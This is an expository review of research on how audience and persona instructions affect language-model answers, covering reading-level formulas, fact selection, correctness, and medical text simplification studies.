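# Audience and persona instructions in language models: does writing for a child or a specialist change what the model gets right, or only how it sounds?

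## What an audience or persona instruction could change, and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should follow the text it has received, called the prompt. Besides asking a question, people often use the prompt to request an explanation that a ten-year-old could follow, mention that they are pharmacists, or tell the model to answer as a physicist or a toddler. These additions take one sentence and no technical skill. They clearly affect how an answer sounds, but it is much less clear whether they also affect which facts it contains, whether it is right, and how much ability the model shows.

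Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-WHY*, suggest that a high school student who asks "Why is the sky blue?" may prefer the answer "Sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules", and a physics graduate "Selective scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of wavelength". A plainer answer for a young child could be "Sunlight hits air and bounces around. Blue light bounces most."

### Four things that could differ

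The physics behind all three answers is the same. Air molecules are far smaller than a wavelength of visible light, and particles that small scatter light with a strength that goes as the inverse fourth power of the wavelength. Physicists call this Rayleigh scattering. Blue light has a wavelength of about 450 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and deep red light about 700, so blue scatters more strongly by a factor of

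(700 / 450)⁴ ≈ 5.9

Someone looking at the sky away from the sun sees only light that the air has deflected, and that light is rich in blue. At sunset, the sun's direct light has passed through a lot of air and lost much of its blue on the way, so the sun looks yellow or red (Gibbs, 1997, *Why is the sky blue?*).

Violet light has a shorter wavelength than blue and scatters more strongly. Light at 400 nanometres scatters about 1.6 times as strongly as light at 450, and Baird (2013), in *Why is the sky blue?*, points out that Rayleigh scattering alone would give a violet sky. Gibbs explains that the sky isn't violet because the sun emits less violet light, the high atmosphere absorbs some of it, and human eyes respond to it weakly. Lange, Rozanov and von Savigny (2023), in *Revisiting the question "Why is the sky blue?"*, recall a demonstration from 1953 that scattering accounts for only a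 third of the blue overhead at sunset, and absorption by ozone for the other two thirds.

An answer for a child and an answer for a physicist could differ in register, selection and correctness. Register is the manner of an answer, meaning its vocabulary, sentence length, tone and examples. "Bounces around" and "scatters" differ in register. Selection is which true facts the answer includes, such as whether it mentions violet or ozone. Correctness is whether its statements are true. Selection and correctness together make up the substance of the answer. Competence is a property of the model rather than the answer, and means what the model can get right under some prompt, whatever it writes under this one.

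A child's version can leave out wavelengths, the fourth power, molecules, ozone and the puzzle about violet without saying anything false. The physicist's sentence also leaves out ozone. A simplification becomes an error when it replaces what it omits with something untrue. "Dust in the air makes the sky blue" is an error, although Gibbs notes that Tyndall and Rayleigh, the physicists who first worked on the problem, believed roughly that. "The sky is blue because the sea is blue" reverses the causation, since the sea seen from a beach is blue partly because it reflects the sky.

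It can be hard to tell an omission from an error. "Blue light bounces most" is literally false, because violet bounces more. A generous reader will take "most" to mean "more than red", and a strict one will mark it wrong. "Blue light bounces more than red" would satisfy both and is only two words longer. Technical terms raise the same difficulty. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) warns that generic paraphrases of terms such as "NP-hard" can make a text more readable but less precise. A writer who replaces "NP-hard" with "very difficult" may think only the register has changed, but the claim has changed too, because "NP-hard" places a problem in an exact mathematical class.

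### Three kinds of prompt

The sentences that people add to a question make different demands on the model, and much confusion comes from treating them alike.

With an audience instruction, such as "explain this to a fifth grader", the user asks for an answer suited to a particular reader. The implied speaker still knows the subject. The user is asking for shorter words and fewer facts, but a false statement would fail the request.

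A user description gives information about the person asking but contains no instruction, so the model has to infer whether to adapt at all. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, for example, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) follow a technical question with a sentence that begins "For reference, I'm a" and ends with an occupation or a demographic group. Some adaptation is sensible, since a pharmacist needs no definition of a common drug name. But the correct answer to an exam question does not depend on who asks it, so a wrong answer caused by a user description is an error however the model interprets the request.

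An assigned persona, such as "you are a physics expert" or "you are a young child", asks the model to imitate someone. If a model playing a four-year-old is asked why the sky is blue, it is arguably following the instruction when it wrongly says that the sky reflects the sea, and arguably disobeying when it cites the inverse fourth power law of scattering.

Whether the sentence about the sea is a mistake depends on the prompt. It is a mistake after "explain this to a fifth grader", and a worrying one after "I left school at fifteen", where it falls on one sort of user. After "you are a young child", it may be good acting. So a result about one kind of prompt does not carry over to another. If a model with a toddler persona fails a science exam, that does not show whether its explanations written for toddlers are true. A long run of true explanations for children would also not show that the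 model gives the same facts to users who mention that they have little schooling.

Some real prompts also combine persona and audience instructions. Joshi and colleagues, for example, tell the model to act as an expert and explain something to a person with a given level of education. Attributing a change in the answer to the audience instruction alone would require a further comparison without the expert role.

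### Competence and performance

A model may give a wrong answer even when it has the ability to give the right one. Linguistics has terms for a similar distinction in people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. Memory limits, distraction and slips affect performance, which is why people who know English still make many false starts in ordinary talk.

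Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines by drawing on studies of infants and chimpanzees. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but clumsy hands could explain that. Psychologists therefore showed infants objects that seemed to float without support, and the infants stared longer at those than at objects resting on a surface, which showed that they did know something about gravity. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim, among people who taught him sign language, but he still failed to acquire its grammar. In both cases, researchers removed an obstacle unrelated to the ability and tested for the ability again.

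Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence for language models without relying on the word "knowledge". Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes by cheating, or knows the material but panics and fails. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers are quick to doubt that a language model's success shows ability, but slow to doubt that its failure shows a lack of ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, lists prompt format, context length and restrictions on the output among the factors that can lower a model's performance.

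An audience instruction or a persona belongs on that list because a prompt does not change the model's weights. These are the numbers, set in training, that the model uses to turn a prompt into probabilities for the next fragment of text. In a new conversation without the child persona, the old answers come back. So a drop in score under that persona cannot mean that the model has permanently lost the physics, and it may mean only that the model is answering as a child would.

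A persona could also cause errors by disrupting the model's written reasoning, which is neither role-play nor lost ability. Millière and Rathkopf stress that models do much better on many problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. A model that talks like a toddler might write fewer steps, or muddled ones, and then get a sum wrong that it would otherwise have got right. That would be a real handicap while the persona lasts. Distinguishing it from pretence takes a further test, such as using the same persona with the working done beforehand, or asking the model afterwards to step out of the role and give the true answer.

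The same reasoning applies to gains. If adding "you are a physics expert" raises a model's score, whatever the model used to answer the additional questions was already in its weights, because the sentence contains no physics. The baseline (the same question without the added sentence) therefore understated what the model could do. Strictly, a prompt changes only how much of a model's competence shows, not the competence itself. But anyone who tries enough prompts will eventually find one under which the model guesses right, so a model should count as able to answer a question only if it does so reliably.

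One proposal is to measure the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text instead of relying on its stated answers. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) treats these probabilities as the model's competence and its responses to prompts as its performance. If a model gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied", its probabilities reflect the grammar, even if it picks the wrong sentence when asked which is better. This method helps less with personas, because the probabilities depend on everything earlier in the prompt. A researcher who measures them after "you are a young child" is still measuring the model in its role.

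### Reading level

Register is the easiest of the four to measure, at least roughly, because formulas exist that turn a text into a school grade. The most common is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The child's answer about the sky has ten words, two sentences and fourteen syllables. That makes 5 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word, so the grade is 1.95 + 16.52 − 15.59, or about 2.9. Here is the same calculation for that text and four others.

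| Text | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight hits air and bounces around. Blue light bounces most. | 5 | 1.40 | 2.9 | Loosely |
| Sunlight hits air and bounces around. Blue light bounces more than red. | 6 | 1.33 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Selective scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of wavelength. | 11 | 1.91 | 11.2 | Yes |
| The sky is blue because the sea is blue. | 9 | 1.11 | 1.0 | No |
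| The sea is blue because the sky is blue. | 9 | 1.11 | 1.0 | In part |

The false sentence about the sky and its mirror image, in the last two rows, share the lowest grade. They contain the same words in a different order, so any formula based on word and sentence length must give them the same grade, although one has the causation backwards and the other is a fair description of the view from a beach. In the second row, correcting the claim about blue light lowered the grade slightly, so making a text accurate does not have to make it harder.

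The Dale-Chall score replaces syllables with a list of words that American fourth-graders know:

score = 0.1579 × (percentage of words not on the list) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence)

If more than 5 per cent of the words are not on the list, 3.6365 is added to the score. A score below 5 suits a fourth-grader, and 9 or more suits a college student. Every word in the sentence about the sea is familiar, so it scores about 0.4. The physicist's sentence scores about 9.9 if "selective", "proportional", "inverse" and "wavelength" are counted as unfamiliar. Fuentes and Mueller print the formula without the 3.6365, so Dale-Chall scores from different papers are not always comparable. They also say, correctly, that a change in complexity may reflect content as well as style. An answer that mentions ozone absorption will score higher partly because "absorption" is a long word, and a reader cannot tell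 from the score whether the increase came from added content or pompous phrasing.

The grades are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, fitted the formula to test results from 531 US Navy personnel, mostly recent recruits, on eighteen passages from Navy training manuals. They deleted every fifth word and asked the participants to fill the gaps. A passage received a given grade if half of the people who read at that grade restored at least 35 per cent of the missing words. The formula was the one that best predicted those grades from word and sentence length, and the report describes it as specifically for Navy use.

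Kincaid and colleagues write that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, but in their own table the new formula missed by more than that on most of the eighteen passages. It graded a passage on when to salute at 9.3, compared with 5.8 based on the recruits' answers, and a passage on uniforms at 6.6, compared with 9.8. The passages averaged 170 words and none came out below grade 5.5, so they give little support for the grade of 1.0 for nine words about the sea. The formula is better at comparing averages over hundreds of answers, where errors in both directions partly cancel, provided that they do not lean the same way for one kind of prompt.

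### Counting facts

Measuring selection requires a different method. Researchers list the separate facts that a full answer could contain, then mark each one as stated, missing or contradicted in each text. The number of missing facts measures selection, and the number of contradicted facts measures correctness.

A short list of facts explaining the sky's colour might be: (1) sunlight contains all the colours; (2) air scatters sunlight; (3) short wavelengths scatter more than long ones; (4) the strength of scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of wavelength; (5) sunlight is weaker in violet; and (6) the eye responds weakly to violet. The corrected child's version covers the second fact and, in plain words, the third, so it scores two out of six. The physicist's sentence also scores two, covering the third and fourth but leaving out air and sunlight, which a physicist already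 has in mind. The sentence about the sea scores zero and adds a falsehood. Because the first two texts have the same total but contain different facts, a useful count has to record which facts are present, and somebody has to decide which ones the reader needed.

*Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) tests whether simple-language definitions of words with several unrelated meanings, such as "bat", still acknowledge that other meanings exist. A definition that says only that a bat is a flying animal is true, but it may leave the reader believing that the word has one meaning.

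An omission can also be deliberate. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) scores the form and content of written explanations of automated predictions separately. The content scores compare the text with the underlying data, including whether it reports the right values and ranks the contributing factors correctly. Explanations for patients score badly on values because the system deliberately withholds raw numbers from them, so a low score is not evidence that what the patient reads is wrong. The study also extracts facts in two ways, by fixed rules and with a language model, and the two often give different scores for the same texts. Fact counts therefore depend on who or what divides a paragraph into facts, and how.

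### Questions with a fixed answer

Correctness is easiest to measure when the answer is a single letter. A letter has no vocabulary, tone or level of detail to adjust for the reader, so any change in a multiple-choice answer is a change of substance. Suppose the question is which colour of visible light air scatters most strongly, and the options are (A) red, (B) green, (C) blue and (D) violet. The right answer is D. If the model answers D at baseline but C once the user has mentioned leaving school early, it has given that user a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

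An answer can change even if the added sentence had no effect. Many models choose partly at random among likely continuations, so they may answer an identical prompt with D once and C the next time. A researcher therefore needs many questions or many repeats before attributing a difference to the prompt. Overall accuracy can also hide changes. If a persona turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score stays the same even though twenty answers changed.

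A multiple-choice test excludes register only if the model replies with a letter. A model playing a toddler may babble about pretty colours instead, and a marking program that looks for a letter will record an error even though the model gave no answer. Style then affects the score, so studies need to report the number of unreadable replies alongside the number of wrong ones. If the toddler persona does reply and picks C, the letter alone cannot show whether the model was imitating a child who thinks that blue bounces most or had itself mistaken the popular explanation for the exact one.

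## Explanations written for readers at different levels

Free-text explanations have no answer key, so researchers need other ways to measure the effect of an audience instruction. Joshi and colleagues asked people to judge which level of schooling an explanation suited, and asked other people whether they had learned anything from it. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had models write five versions of the same answer and counted the changes from each version to the next.

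### Three levels of schooling

Joshi and colleagues started from 50 everyday questions, such as why glass is transparent and why people get divorced, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write about 30,000 more. They removed near-duplicates by hand and dropped any question, such as why quantum entanglement is paradoxical, that one of three crowdworkers felt unable to answer even with outside help. Of the 13,392 questions left, 6,217 were about science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the rest covered subjects such as law, history and culture.

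Four models then answered every question for three users: one with only an American elementary school education, one who had finished high school and was a layperson in the subject, and one with a PhD in it. Joshi and colleagues meant all three to be adults, although "elementary school" suggests a child, and GPT-4 often wrote as if for one, with references to "playing in the park" or "other kids".

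The researchers ended every prompt with an instruction to leave out greetings and "ornamental words" so that the answers would differ in knowledge and not only in style. That makes sense for a study of substance, but the results don't show how GPT-4 writes for a child without that instruction.

The prompts differed in more than the user's schooling. Joshi and colleagues told the model that the PhD holder would check important information against the answer and might teach from it. They described the high-school graduate as curious and gave the elementary user no purpose. A longer, more detailed answer for the PhD holder could therefore be due to the possible teaching use as much as to the degree. A default prompt kept the expert role but said nothing about the user, so comparing the other prompts with it at least holds that role constant.

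### Judging the level

For 400 of the questions, three people read each GPT-4 explanation without knowing its intended reader and chose the level of schooling it suited. The majority choice matched the intended level about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing among three levels.

Raters placed most of the explanations at high-school level. An answer about blood types for the user with elementary schooling mentioned antigens, and raters placed it at that level. An answer about sweating for the PhD holder mentioned the hypothalamus and homeostasis, but raters also placed it at high-school level, partly because they found the topic simple and the sentences easy to follow. A few answers were off by two levels, including GPT-4's graduate explanation of why carnivorous plants eat insects, which raters thought would suit someone with elementary schooling.

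For 40 questions, Joshi and colleagues also searched the web for a human-written explanation at each level. Raters placed 79 per cent of these at the intended level, compared with 50 per cent of GPT-4's. The gap doesn't measure how much better people are than GPT-4 at writing for a given reader, because two of the researchers searched for each text separately and then agreed on the best one. They could reject any page that missed its level, whereas GPT-4 had one attempt.

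The researchers also took graduate texts from research papers, high-school texts from blogs and general websites, and elementary texts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). Each of these sources has a recognisable style, and nobody had told GPT-4 to write like a journal. The instructions for raters may have made the graduate style especially easy to spot, because they included a dense passage about solar zenith angles and the absorption bands of ozone as an example of graduate writing.

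The version of GPT-4 used was also old by the time the study appeared, dating from June 2023 according to a vendor's page, Telnyx's *GPT-4 0613*. The 50 per cent figure applies to that version and these prompts, and later models may do better or worse.

Joshi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 learned to write simply about certain topics from forums like ELI5. When raters judged an answer simpler than intended, the question was more likely to resemble one on ELI5. This fits their suspicion, but people tend to ask everyday questions on ELI5, and these may have fairly simple answers for any reader.

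### What readers learned

In a second study, Joshi and colleagues asked readers about their own needs. They recruited adults with no formal qualifications, a high-school education, or a graduate degree in physics or psychology. Each participant read an explanation at a random level and said whether it introduced a concept new to them. Participants who answered no received the next harder explanation. Those who answered yes then said whether the new concept connected with anything they already knew, and received the next easier explanation if it did not. An explanation counted as informative only if it introduced a new concept that the reader could connect with existing knowledge.

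This comes closer than the rating study to measuring how well a model selects facts for its reader. A well-chosen fact is slightly beyond what the reader already knows. A physicist learns nothing from being told that air scatters light, and someone who left school early gets little from the term "solar zenith angle" without a definition.

On average across the groups, readers found the web texts informative for 20 per cent more questions than GPT-4's explanations. This is a relative difference, so if GPT-4's explanations were informative for 50 questions in a hundred, the web texts would be informative for 60. Physics graduates were the hardest to satisfy, with GPT-4 giving them an informative explanation at their own level for only 19 per cent of the questions.

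Joshi and colleagues gave GPT-4 an advantage by using only explanations that raters had already placed at the intended level. The answers for graduates therefore sounded right for that level, but graduates still learned little from them. A psychology graduate who read a long answer about how sleep repairs tissue, clears waste from the brain and strengthens memories wrote that it seemed like common knowledge.

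The questions are partly to blame, because crowdworkers had removed the specialised ones, and a physicist would learn little from any explanation of why we have day and night. But the researchers found more informative texts on the web for the same 40 questions, so GPT-4 could have included more. It wrote in a graduate-level style without choosing facts that a graduate would need.

### Reading levels and the drift to the middle

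For the full set of questions, Joshi and colleagues relied on readability formulas. The most useful here is the Flesch reading ease score. Like the grade formula, it is based on sentence length and syllables, but a higher score means an easier text. A score of 90 to 100 suits a fifth-grader, 50 to 60 the last three years of high school, and 30 to 50 college.

| Model | Elementary | High school | Graduate | Default |
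|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 30.9 |

Three of the four models wrote more plainly for users with less schooling. The fourth, a small Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, hardly changed. But only one average readability score in the table, Llama's 60.9, falls outside the bands for late high school and college. Joshi and colleagues use the term "interpretation collapse" for this pattern, in which the scores differ but the corresponding school grades barely do. In their summary, they describe the levels as indistinguishable. That is too strong for GPT-4, whose elementary and graduate answers differ by an average of 19 points, a statistically significant difference.

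GPT-4 produced that difference mostly by using shorter words. Its sentences stayed at adult length, averaging 18.4 words for the elementary user and 20.0 for the PhD holder. In the formula, each extra word per sentence lowers the score by 1.015 points, so sentence length explains only 1.6 of the 19 points, and shorter words explain the rest. The elementary answers were also about half as long, at roughly 85 words against 170.

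The subject of a question affected readability almost as much as the intended reader did. GPT-4's answers to non-scientific questions for the elementary user scored 47.9, making them harder to read than its answers to scientific questions for the high-school graduate, which scored 53.3. This is partly because the formula treats long words such as "government" and "society" as difficult, even though they are familiar.

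Joshi and colleagues' figures don't fully support their claim that the default answers resemble the high-school ones on every measure. GPT-4's default answers averaged 5.1 sentences, close to the 4.6 of its elementary answers and well below the 7.1 of its high-school ones. The default answers' reading ease fell between high-school and graduate level. For the smaller models, the default was about as hard to read as the graduate version. The "middle" these answers drift towards is the prose of an educated adult, well above the middle of the school system.

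In *Classroom AI*, Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026) found the same clustering in several other models, using a vote among seven readability formulas. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 12,000 questions from ELI5 without being told who the reader was. It wrote 87 per cent of its answers at middle-school or high-school level, and fewer than one in a thousand at the level of grades 1 to 4. In *EduAdapt*, Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed (2025) told openly available models the pupil's grade and found that they had the most trouble writing suitable answers for grades 1 to 5.

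This drift happens mostly because models follow the instruction unreliably, not because they can't write at the requested level. Oh and colleagues needed simple texts for training, so they prompted an ordinary Llama model in 54 ways for each question, varying the grade and the maximum sentence length. A sixth of the prompts named first grade, but only 5.6 per cent of the 1.29 million texts they collected were at the level of grades 1 and 2.

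Oh and colleagues then trained a separate version of GPT-4o mini for each of six levels. These versions hit the intended level 36 percentage points more often than prompting did. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the researchers used the same formulas to sort the training texts and to score the results. However, people who ranked the answers by difficulty largely agreed with the intended order. One of them remarked that a young child would struggle with a sublayer of a computer network however clearly the model explained it, which is a difficulty the formulas can't detect.

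### How something happens and what it is for

Joshi and colleagues also looked at the kind of reason each explanation gave. A plant sheds pollen because the tips of its anthers dry out, which is a mechanism, and in order to reproduce, which is a function. Both reasons are true, so a writer who gives only one is choosing between them.

A small Llama model labelled the explanations. It classed 55 per cent of GPT-4's answers for the elementary user as describing a mechanism, compared with 57 per cent for the high-school graduate and 64 per cent for the PhD holder. The share also rose with education for the other models, though it barely changed for the distilled DeepSeek model. Joshi and colleagues connect this pattern with research on young children, who often prefer explanations based on purpose, but the elementary user in their study was an adult.

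The description of the user had a small effect on how often GPT-4 gave a mechanism, compared with the subject of the question. For the elementary user, GPT-4 described a mechanism in 88 per cent of its answers to scientific questions and 26 per cent of its answers to other questions. Still, the effect of the user's description is the study's best evidence that it changed which reasons GPT-4 gave, and not only how it worded them.

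Some functional explanations are false, though. Joshi and colleagues give an example of a functional answer to why the sky is blue, which is that a blue sky has a prettier contrast. This is false because the sky's colour has no purpose. The "functional" label covers both this statement and the true one about pollen, so the nine-point difference could be harmless selection among true explanations or could include some errors.

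### Five versions of one answer

Panigrahi and August built a program that uses audience instructions to prepare several versions of an answer and lets the reader choose one with a slider, so the model doesn't have to guess what the reader needs. Sixteen people, most of them students or researchers in technical fields, used the program to explore a topic they knew little about. Each person also explored another topic with an ordinary chatbot.

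Thirteen of the 16 participants liked being able to adjust the answer. When they moved the slider towards simpler text, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter answer. Ten said that the five versions should differ more, and six of those ten found some neighbouring versions hard to tell apart.

These wishes, together with earlier research, gave Panigrahi and August their three measures:

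- Jargon is the percentage of words that are not on the Dale-Chall list of 3,000 familiar words.
- Information is the number of separate facts in the text, as counted by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers inspected 25 examples of its work.
- Length is the number of characters.

They then tested five recent models on 98 scientific questions, each with an expert's answer. In a single prompt, they told the model to rewrite that answer for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher, using no outside information. The task was to choose which of the expert's facts to keep for each reader and how to word them, so it didn't require knowledge of the science.

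The table shows the percentage of questions where a measure rose at all four steps from the simplest version to the most advanced. The last two columns come from a variant in which the five readers were a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert.

| Model | Jargon | Facts | Length | Jargon, child to expert | Facts, child to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 32 | 98 | 18 | 51 |
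| GPT-5 mini | 13 | 14 | 77 | 27 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 43 | 100 | 60 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46 | 33 | 87 | 80 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 24 | 99 | 47 | 37 |

Panigrahi and August emphasise the 46 per cent for jargon, the best result for the original five readers, and compare it with 33 per cent for facts. Both figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The same model did better on facts without thinking, reaching 43 per cent. All three measures rose together for at most 17 per cent of the questions.

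The 51 per cent that GPT-5.1 reached for facts in the child-to-expert variant is far above chance, although Panigrahi and August describe it as close to chance. Five different values can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, only one of which rises at every step. A model that shuffled its versions at random would therefore succeed for 0.8 per cent of the questions, or less than one of the 98. Even GPT-5.1's 5 per cent for jargon is six times that. Fifty per cent would be the chance level for a single step.

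A requirement to get four steps right in a row also makes a fairly consistent model look erratic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking raised the number of facts at each of the four steps for 80.6, 80.6, 78.6 and 83.7 per cent of the questions. If its successes at different steps were independent, it would get all four right this often:

0.806 × 0.806 × 0.786 × 0.837 ≈ 0.43

That is the 43 per cent in the table, so a model can add facts at about four steps in five and still fail on most questions.

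Every model raised the share of jargon most reliably between the college student and the junior PhD student, doing so for 88 to 100 per cent of the questions. At the last step, from postdoctoral to senior researcher, GPT-5.1 raised it for only 28 per cent. Ties were rare, so it must have lowered the share for about seven questions in ten, which is too often to be chance. GPT-5.1 seems to write more plainly for senior researchers than for postdocs, although its explanations for senior researchers were usually longer and contained more facts.

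A version for a more expert reader isn't clearly wrong if it doesn't add facts or jargon. Panigrahi and August asked only for a level of complexity that each reader would understand, and a senior researcher understands plain words. Their standard, that each version should add more, makes sense for a slider, where someone who moves the handle up expects more of everything. It is a weaker test of whether a version suits its reader, because an expert may prefer a short answer that leaves out the basics.

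The versions were easier to tell apart when the intended readers differed more in expertise, but the gains varied by model. From the original readers to the child-to-expert variant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking improved from 46 to 80 per cent on jargon but only from 33 to 41 per cent on facts. DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved more on jargon, while the two GPT models improved more on facts, with GPT-5.1 going from 32 to 51 per cent. Whether a change of reader affects wording more than content may therefore depend on the model. The variant is also rather artificial, because children rarely ask about topics such as optomechanical cooling.

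Panigrahi and August repeated the original test with 459 more questions, using source answers written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of experts. The pattern was similar, but the results were weaker. GPT-5.1 raised jargon throughout for 2 per cent of the questions and facts for 26 per cent. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 4 and 6 per cent.

### Simpler texts that are longer

The slider study treats a shorter text with fewer facts as the simpler one, which is usually right, but a writer can also make a text easier by adding to it. Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, give the example of a news story about Egyptian mummies, in which scientists check whether the arteries had hardened. The editor who simplified the story added two statements that were not in the original: that an artery is a tube that moves blood through the body, and that it could show whether the person had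 been healthy.

Editors who simplify articles for young readers sometimes add new content, a practice Srikanth and Li named elaborative simplification. They compared 1,042 news articles with versions that professional editors had rewritten for young readers, and confirmed 1,299 sentences that added new content. Some were definitions that would fit into any article, such as the one for "artery", while others were conclusions that made sense only in their own story. For example, in an article about a girl who attends two schools each year, the editor added that switching between schools makes it harder to learn.

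Elaboration complicates all three of the slider study's measures. It makes a simple text longer, and it adds facts, since a definition is also a fact. The study measures jargon as a percentage, so a few extra sentences in everyday words will lower it even if every technical term stays. An editor who cuts three details and adds three explanations produces a very different text with the same number of facts.

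Panigrahi and August noticed elaboration in their own results, but in text for the more expert readers, who should need it least. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the term "meta-reason" in a version for senior PhD students, then explained the idea in plain language in the version for postdocs. The postdoc version was longer but had a smaller share of jargon and fewer facts. This may be one reason length rose much more reliably than the other measures.

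Removing sentences can mislead readers by omission, but adding an explanation requires new knowledge, which the writer may get wrong. Panigrahi and August told the models to use only the expert's answer, but they do not report checking whether the models followed this instruction.

### Which facts, and whether they are true

Both studies give some evidence that an audience instruction affects which facts a model includes. GPT-4 wrote twice as much for the PhD holder and gave somewhat more mechanisms, and the newer models usually added facts for more expert readers. But neither team recorded which facts appeared in which version. Panigrahi and August reported only totals, and Joshi and colleagues compared the vocabulary of different versions, a method that would count a change from "bits of air" to "molecules" as new information. The strongest sign that models choose content poorly is that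 the graduates read explanations that sounded suitable for them and learned nothing.

Neither study measures correctness. A rater can judge whether an explanation suits a high-school graduate without knowing whether it is true. The slider study counts any separate statement as a "fact", so an invented one raises the count as much as a true one.

One example shows how a wrong explanation could be scored as a success. GPT-4 told a participant without formal qualifications that people who are tired or bored take in less oxygen because their breathing slows, and that yawning helps them take in a lot of air. The participant wrote that this was new to them and explained why we yawn. Joshi and colleagues scored the explanation as informative and matched to the reader. But the oxygen theory of yawning has not held up well. In 1987, the psychologist Robert Provine and two colleagues found that breathing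 pure oxygen did not change how much people yawned.

Tests with fixed answers haven't shown whether explanations written for different levels are equally accurate. Oh and colleagues found that their grade-specific models did about as well as the original on multiple-choice science questions, which suggests that the training had not damaged the models' knowledge but doesn't show that their simple explanations were true. Naeem and colleagues report that SmolLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, chose the right option for 37 per cent of questions for grades 1 and 2 and 73 per cent of those for grades 9 to 12. The questions changed along with the grade, and nobody asked the same questions without mentioning a grade, so these results can't show whether writing for small children makes a model less accurate.

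Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, scored the accuracy of explanations written for eleven groups, such as philosophers and game developers, rather than for different levels of schooling. They asked small open models 97 science questions. Some prompts only named the group, while others also described how its members write and what they know. A classifier estimated how well each explanation fitted the group, and an automatic check measured how many of its statements Wikipedia supported.

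The fuller prompts improved the fit but reduced the share of supported statements. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fit rose from 0.22 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of supported statements fell from 33 to 26 per cent. For the other two small models, that share fell by two or three percentage points. Fichtel and colleagues also tried adjusting the models' internal activity directly, which a prompt cannot do. In the most extreme case, the fit reached 0.80 and the share of supported statements fell below 10 per cent.

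Fichtel and colleagues see a trade-off between tailoring and factual precision, and warn that only the differences between these scores are meaningful, not their absolute values. Even the differences are hard to interpret, because the check compares each explanation with an encyclopedia article on the question's topic. One explanation of DNA for game developers is mostly about how a game's code handles player input and manages game state. Those statements are true, but an article about DNA would not support them, so an explanation can score lower for going off topic as well as for getting the biology wrong.

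## Medical text rewritten for patients

Medical text allows a better test of correctness than everyday questions do, because researchers can often check the simpler version against its source, such as a doctor's note or a research abstract. Errors also matter more in medical text than in everyday answers.

### The first-grader request in 2023

Early work measured only reading level. Amin, Mayes and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Google Bard, and Microsoft Bing to Improve Health Literacy*, asked chatbots to explain up to 288 childhood conditions. When asked simply to "explain" a condition, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote at about grade 13 and GPT-4 at about grade 14, which is college level. Adding "to a first grader" lowered the medians by about six grades, to 7.3 and 7.9, still more than six grades above the level requested.

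The median answer also shrank, from 161 words to 67 for ChatGPT-3.5 and from 264 to 74 for GPT-4. Unless the longer answers were mostly padding, the shorter ones must have left out a lot. Amin and colleagues expected the answers to be accurate but left checking this to later studies.

### Omitted, blurred and false

A writer who simplifies a medical text can leave out a fact, replace it with a vaguer statement that is still true, or get it wrong.

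In *PERCS*, Salvi, Chawla and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of errors that two physicians used to correct 2,000 summaries of medical abstracts. GPT-4 had written the summaries for readers ranging from laypeople to medical experts. Some of the listed errors omit a fact, such as a notable side effect. Others make a fact less precise, such as calling an anti-inflammatory drug a "painkiller", a word that also covers drugs that barely affect inflammation. Others make the text false, such as changing "may help" to "proven cure" or 5 mg to 50 mg.

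Simplifying even a short sentence can make it less accurate in more than one way. *MedReadCtrl* (Tran, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical note that reads "She developed a frequent dry cough about 2 weeks ago." The model's simpler version says the cough began "a couple of weeks ago" and adds that "it makes her throat feel dry".

"A couple of weeks" is a harmless change of register. The rewrite omits "frequent," however, and it applies "dry" to the throat instead of the cough, which makes the sentence false. A dry cough is one that brings up no phlegm. The patient is no longer told about this symptom and is instead told about a dry throat, though the note does not mention the throat.

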